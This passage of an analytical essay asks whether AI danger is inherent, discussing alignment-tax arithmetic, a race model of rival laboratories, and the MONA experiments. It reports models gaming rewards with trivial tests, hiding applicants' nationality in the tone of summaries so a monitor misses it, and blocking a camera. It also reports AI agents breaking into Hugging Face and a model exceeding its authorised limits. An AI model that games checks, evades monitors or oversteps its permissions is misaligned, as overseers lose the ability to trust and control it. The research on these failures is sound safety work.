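The objection is more serious when no acceptable plan reaches the threshold. Sometimes this is because the task is harmful. No safe system will seize control of every government, and it would be odd to call that a design flaw. But a task may also have a harmless solution that only a dangerous kind of search would find. Finding a cure for ageing, for example, might take a system that sets its own goals and experiments for decades with little supervision, even if the cure were an ordinary pill.

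Nobody has shown that there are solutions no safe system can produce, and it would be hard to show, because one would have to rule out every safe way of searching. The claim is false for any solution that someone can write down, such as the recipe for a pill, because a safe program could print it. But nobody can write that program without already knowing the recipe. The objection should therefore be that some solutions may be out of reach for any safe system that has to find them itself.

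In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes an argument of this kind about the task of stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He denies that any AI weak enough to be passively safe would be strong enough to do this. If he is right, a safe design could match its rivals at medicine, physics and engineering and still fail at the task he considers most urgent. That would support the every-world claim but wouldn't save the every-AI claim.

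### Thresholds that move

The opposite complaint is that requiring a match makes a claim of inherent risk impossible to refute. If a safe design has to equal dangerous systems in every respect, it will always be disqualified, because it will always fall short somewhere. The philosopher Antony Flew described a man who insists that no Scotsman would commit a certain crime. When he hears of a Scotsman who did, he replies that no *true* Scotsman would. In the same way, someone can protect the claim that superintelligence is dangerous by deciding that any safe system isn't truly superintelligent.

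The complaint is justified if the match has to include harmful behaviour, because then no safe system could qualify. But a safe design could still be a counterexample if it only has to match the risky one's abilities. A locksmith is able to burgle houses but doesn't, and a safe AI might similarly be able to break into a computer network but never do so without permission.

Sometimes the feature that defines a product is also the source of its danger. Motorcycles can fall over because they have two wheels, and building a four-wheeled vehicle wouldn't refute this, because it wouldn't be a motorcycle. Still, most people who need to get to work can take a car instead. If "advanced AI" means a system that pursues ambitious goals in the world without supervision, loss of control may be inherent in it in the same way. The practical question would then be whether people need such a system or could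 use something safer instead.

Pessimists can also fairly deny that they have raised the level of capability that a safe design must reach. Yudkowsky expects some of the worst problems to appear only at dangerous levels of capability, so he can accept that a weaker system is safe without changing his position. It would be reasonable to suspect him of avoiding refutation only if he had named a lower level beforehand. But unless someone names a level, readers can't tell whether a pessimist is clarifying a position or retreating from it.

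The remedy is to state the threshold in advance, in terms of tasks and without mentioning danger. For example, a pessimist might claim that any AI that predicts the results of new biology experiments better than the best human teams will carry a serious risk of loss of control. If LawZero built a system that met this standard, and had good evidence that it was safe, the claim would be false. The pessimist could not then object that the system is unable to run a company. They could still claim that any AI able to run a company is dangerous, but that would be a new claim needing its own argument.

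## Whether the safe design must survive competition

In the early 1920s, researchers at General Motors found that both ethanol and a lead compound could stop petrol engines from knocking, a fault in which part of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment. The lead compound was cheaper, so oil companies added it to petrol for decades, even though lead was a known poison. Governments eventually banned it, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. The danger was never inherent in petrol, because safer petrol was possible from the beginning, but for about fifty years this did little to protect the people who breathed the fumes.

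A safe AI design could end up in the same position. *Competitiveness* means that a safe design is cheap, fast and useful enough for developers to choose it over unsafe ones. An uncompetitive design can still refute the claim that every AI above some level of capability is dangerous. But some people who call the danger inherent mean that competition will always bring dangerous systems into use, even if safe ones are possible.

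### What a safe design can cost

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two parts. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train a system in the proposed way without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

A design can be affordable to train but not useful enough to compete. One of the eleven proposals Hubinger reviews is "microscope AI", in which researchers train a predictor and then study its internal workings to find out what it has learned, without ever letting it act. Hubinger expects powerful predictors to be affordable to train, though extracting their knowledge may not be. He is less sure that the result would be useful enough. It might suit a chief executive who makes a few important decisions,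 since a human is involved anyway. It wouldn't suit work that consists of millions of small decisions, each worth too little to justify paying a person to make it.

Another proposal, "STEM AI", would learn only science, engineering and mathematics, and nothing about people. It could be worth a fortune if it cured major diseases. But Hubinger points out that it couldn't help make other AI systems safe, because its safety depends on not modelling humans. It might also produce technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build, so a design can be safe in itself and sell well but still leave the world in more danger.

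*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the same two tests to predictors, under the names implementation competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Scientist AI would have to pass both to replace the agents that companies now sell.

Hubinger also considers the proposal to do nothing. It carries no direct risk of catastrophe, but he rejects it because it would not change what happens. That standard is reasonable for a plan to make the world safer but too strict for a counterexample, which only has to exist.

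### The alignment tax

A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the *alignment tax* as the extra cost of making an AI aligned rather than unaligned. In an introduction to the idea, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. At one, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other, an aligned system loses all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the truth to be somewhere in between.

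The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with the tax. Developers can accept it, either because someone persuades them to or because they agree to do so together. Researchers can also reduce it by finding ways to make systems safe that put developers at less of a disadvantage.

Let $V$ be what a system is worth to its owner and $C$ what it costs to build and run, with subscripts for the safe and the unsafe version. Then

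$$\text{tax} = (V_{\text{unsafe}} - C_{\text{unsafe}}) - (V_{\text{safe}} - C_{\text{safe}}).$$

Suppose the unsafe system is worth $100 million and costs $40 million, while the safe one is worth $90 million and costs $45 million. The tax is $15 million, and a developer who cares only about money will build the unsafe system. Now suppose that neither design changes, but a new liability law makes the developer expect to pay $20 million for harm the unsafe system does. The unsafe system's net value falls from $60 million to $40 million, so the developer will build the safe one, which is worth $45 million after costs.

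### Why competition might make the danger inherent

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The third, which concerns the tax, is that capable, planning AI systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 40%, assuming that the first two were true. Multiplying his six estimates gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe, which he later raised to more than 10%.

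The premise assumes that safe systems are possible, and compares how hard they are to build with how hard it is to build something worse that people would still want. The relevant tax is therefore larger than that of any one safety technique. A technique that makes AI both safer and more useful may have a tax of zero or less. But the gap Carlsmith describes remains if the easiest attractive system to build is still dangerous.

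Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection applies to AI systems. It requires variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because many developers build different models, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour AI systems that replace people, deceive others and gain power.

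A small advantage is enough for this kind of process. Suppose safe and unsafe systems start with equal shares of a market, and the use of safe systems grows by 20% a quarter while the use of unsafe ones grows by 25%. After $t$ quarters the safe share is

$$\frac{1.20^t}{1.20^t + 1.25^t}.$$

After five years, use of safe systems has grown 38-fold, but their share has fallen to about 31%. After ten years, their share is about 16%.

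But selection doesn't always favour the dangerous variant. People bred dogs from the tamer wolves, for example. The argument holds only if dangerous traits help an AI system to spread, which depends on what buyers want and can see. A buyer will avoid an agent that obviously breaks into other companies' computers, but not one that does so unnoticed while getting excellent results. Hendrycks proposes countermeasures, including institutions that encourage cooperation, so he doesn't regard the outcome as fixed.

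### A race between two laboratories

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the problem as a game. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by $\Delta$. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values the rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between them. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the rival can win by choosing a level just below $s - \Delta$, which is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. So the rival has no reason to cut corners as long as

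$$s - \Delta \leq (1-e)s, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With a lead of 0.3, the leader's options depend entirely on how the teams feel about each other:

| Enmity $e$ | Highest safety the leader can keep | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster) | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams to the race can increase the danger. They were surprised to find that giving teams more information can also increase it, because teams that know how close the race is have more reason to take risks.

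### Why a weak safe system may not help

Yudkowsky's sponge is safe but doesn't stop anyone else from building something lethal. The example is part of a longer argument in his essay for MIRI. He writes that computer chips are everywhere, algorithms keep improving, and two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all hold back, they gain time, but less powerful ones eventually catch up.

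He concludes that whoever first builds a safe powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", something that prevents everyone else from building an unsafe one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this but uses it to indicate roughly how much power the task would take. Such a system could kill everyone, and only its design would keep it from doing so.

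This is a much harder test than competing for customers. In the market example, swapping the growth rates would give safe systems a 69% share after five years, which would be a commercial success. But the other 31% would still be unsafe, and if a single unsafe system could end the world, the safe majority would do little to prevent it. A large market share therefore wouldn't refute the every-world claim.

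But Yudkowsky himself states an exception to this argument. Holding back only delays the danger unless all progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. He considers such a halt very unlikely, but it depends on governments, and nothing about AI rules it out.

### Whether the pressure belongs to AI

Critics reply that all these arguments are about markets and states. The race model, for example, assumes that a safe AI is possible, because it includes a level of safety at which the risk is zero. The chance of disaster in the model falls from 70% to zero when only the teams' attitudes change. The calculation of market shares also assumes that safe systems exist and work, so it doesn't test whether they are possible.

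On this view, competition is what Winner would call an external condition. The danger comes from AI combined with rivalry, just as the lead in the air came from petrol combined with oil companies that wanted a cheap additive. Someone who says that AI is inherently dangerous because companies compete is describing a fact about companies rather than about AI. A world with one careful developer, or with strict, well-enforced rules, would have the same technology but less risk.

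The reply is right about what the word means, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Rivalry between states is contingent too, and nobody has managed to abolish it. Leaded petrol did its harm gradually, so governments could take half a century to act and still help the survivors. But if Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure of AI would kill everyone, rules made after the harm would come too late.

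Other critics doubt that safety has to burden the developer. A model fresh from pretraining only continues whatever text it receives, so most customers have little use for it. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. This training greatly restricts what the model writes but also makes it worth paying for, so companies didn't need a safety campaign to persuade them to do it. Some limits may cost almost nothing, since no customer wants an AI that makes plans for the next billion years. And a few large companies with high profits can absorb a small safety cost that would ruin a firm in a crowded market.

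The example of instruction-following is weaker than it looks, because the training teaches a model both to follow instructions, which makes it more useful and possibly more dangerous, and to refuse some requests, which makes it safer but slightly less useful to some customers. Customers buy models trained to do both, but a developer could sell one trained only to follow instructions. The point about planning is better, although companies do want agents that work alone for weeks. Researchers can measure how much a shorter planning horizon reduces an agent's usefulness.

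### An experiment with short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind. It is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way that its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase all the rewards that follow, so it can teach a system to spend early steps setting up a trick that pays off later. The name MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It adjusts each action using only the immediate reward $r_t$ and an approval score $a_t$:

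$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t.$$

An overseer sets the approval score by estimating how useful the step will be in the long run, without seeing what it leads to. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer in advance.

In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. The results were similar across ten training runs of each kind.

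In the second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decide using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time, but their cash flow only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for references to nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model made about the best decisions possible without knowing the nationality, so it scored lower than the ordinary model.

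In the third test, a simple program pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid, and a camera was supposed to end the game after one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data the DeepMind team released for a neural-network version of this test. With ordinary training, the program blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%.

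The tax in these experiments depends on how it is measured. MONA nearly always gets a lower training score than ordinary training does, because ordinary training maximises that score and MONA doesn't. But the tax was negative when measured by whether the code worked, so buyers who could see this would prefer MONA. If they can see only the score, they will prefer the system that cheats, which is the kind of system Carlsmith meant when he wrote of systems that look attractive to deploy.

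Part of the coding result also depends on details of the setup. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that the language model that rated the tests probably gave thorough ones higher ratings, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. Without that bias, short-sighted training would not have specifically rewarded good tests. A penalty for long programs also helped by discouraging code that simply listed the expected answers, a one-step form of cheating that MONA isn't designed to stop.

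The need for an approval score could put the method at a competitive disadvantage. The box experiments had a perfect overseer, which is unavailable for most real work. Heath replaced it with a trained model, and the best version still never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, since that run had 1,536 steps and the original experiments had about a million. The figure is therefore little evidence of how much performance the method would sacrifice in practice, but the run does show that a system can avoid cheating by doing very little.

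A developer could try to recover the lost performance by making approval depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues did this in the loan experiment, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. They describe a range of ways to construct approval, and those that depend more on outcomes generally score higher but are less safe. Competition would push developers towards the less safe ones.

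They also accept that using MONA would mean missing some brilliant ideas. AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer who shared their view would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of January 2025 because the harm those systems could do was limited, but eighteen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

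### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

A larger group of experiments measures what safety training does to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the cost precisely. Let $J_r(\theta_0)$ be the model's performance on reasoning problems before safety training and $J_r(\theta)$ its performance afterwards. Then

$$\text{safety tax} = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big).$$

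If a model solves 80 of 100 problems before safety training and 74 after it, the tax is six percentage points. If it solves 83 afterwards, the tax is zero, because this definition doesn't allow negative values. The tax therefore can't show whether safety training improved performance.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason, then to refuse harmful requests, and tested them at each stage. Learning to reason made the models less safe. The safety training restored much of their safety but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. They compared two sets of safety data, and the one that improved safety more also lowered accuracy more. They concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but only for training that follows this sequence.

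Later work has tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning, or freezing the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds artificial texts to the pretraining data to improve the model's behavior. It reports only a marginal effect on general abilities, and notes that developers are more likely to adopt methods that are cheap and easy to add to their existing work.

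Reviewers of this research disagree about whether the safety tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and finds that a slight loss remains even with methods designed to reduce it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the experiments measure different things and don't justify assuming an unavoidable loss. The second judgement seems better supported. An experiment can show that a particular method caused a loss, but the 2025 survey's definition assumes the loss is inevitable, which the experiments would have to establish.

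These results have a more basic limitation for the dispute about inherent risk. They mostly measure what developers give up by teaching an existing model to refuse harmful requests. That protects against misuse, but a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still resist being switched off. The experiments also modify models built in the usual way, so we can't learn from them what developers would give up by replacing those models with a different design.

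### What Scientist AI would cost

In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that his method need not cost more than current ones. Nobody has tested this publicly. A test would require comparing a working Predictor with an ordinary model trained with the same computing power.

The published design gives some reasons for doubt. Sorting the text into observations and claims would add to the cost before training begins. In use, each answer takes at least three predictions, including the guardrail's two estimates of harm, while a chatbot would need one response. The extra estimates may take little compute compared with a long chain of reasoning, and honest probabilities may be worth paying for, particularly in science and medicine. In Hubinger's terms, Bengio's claim is mainly about training competitiveness, so it could be true even if customers want agents.

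### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race model, in which the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. The change is good evidence that competition affects even a company that presents itself as unusually careful.

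In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave up income, at least for a while, although its rivals hadn't agreed to do the same. Developers in a race can therefore sometimes bear the cost of safety alone.

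The reasons may have been partly commercial. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had already had to explain the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, the decision supports the view that some safety pays for itself, but it gives less reason to expect restraint over faults that customers wouldn't notice. Keeping a model from the public also doesn't prevent a loss of control inside the company, where the July attack began.
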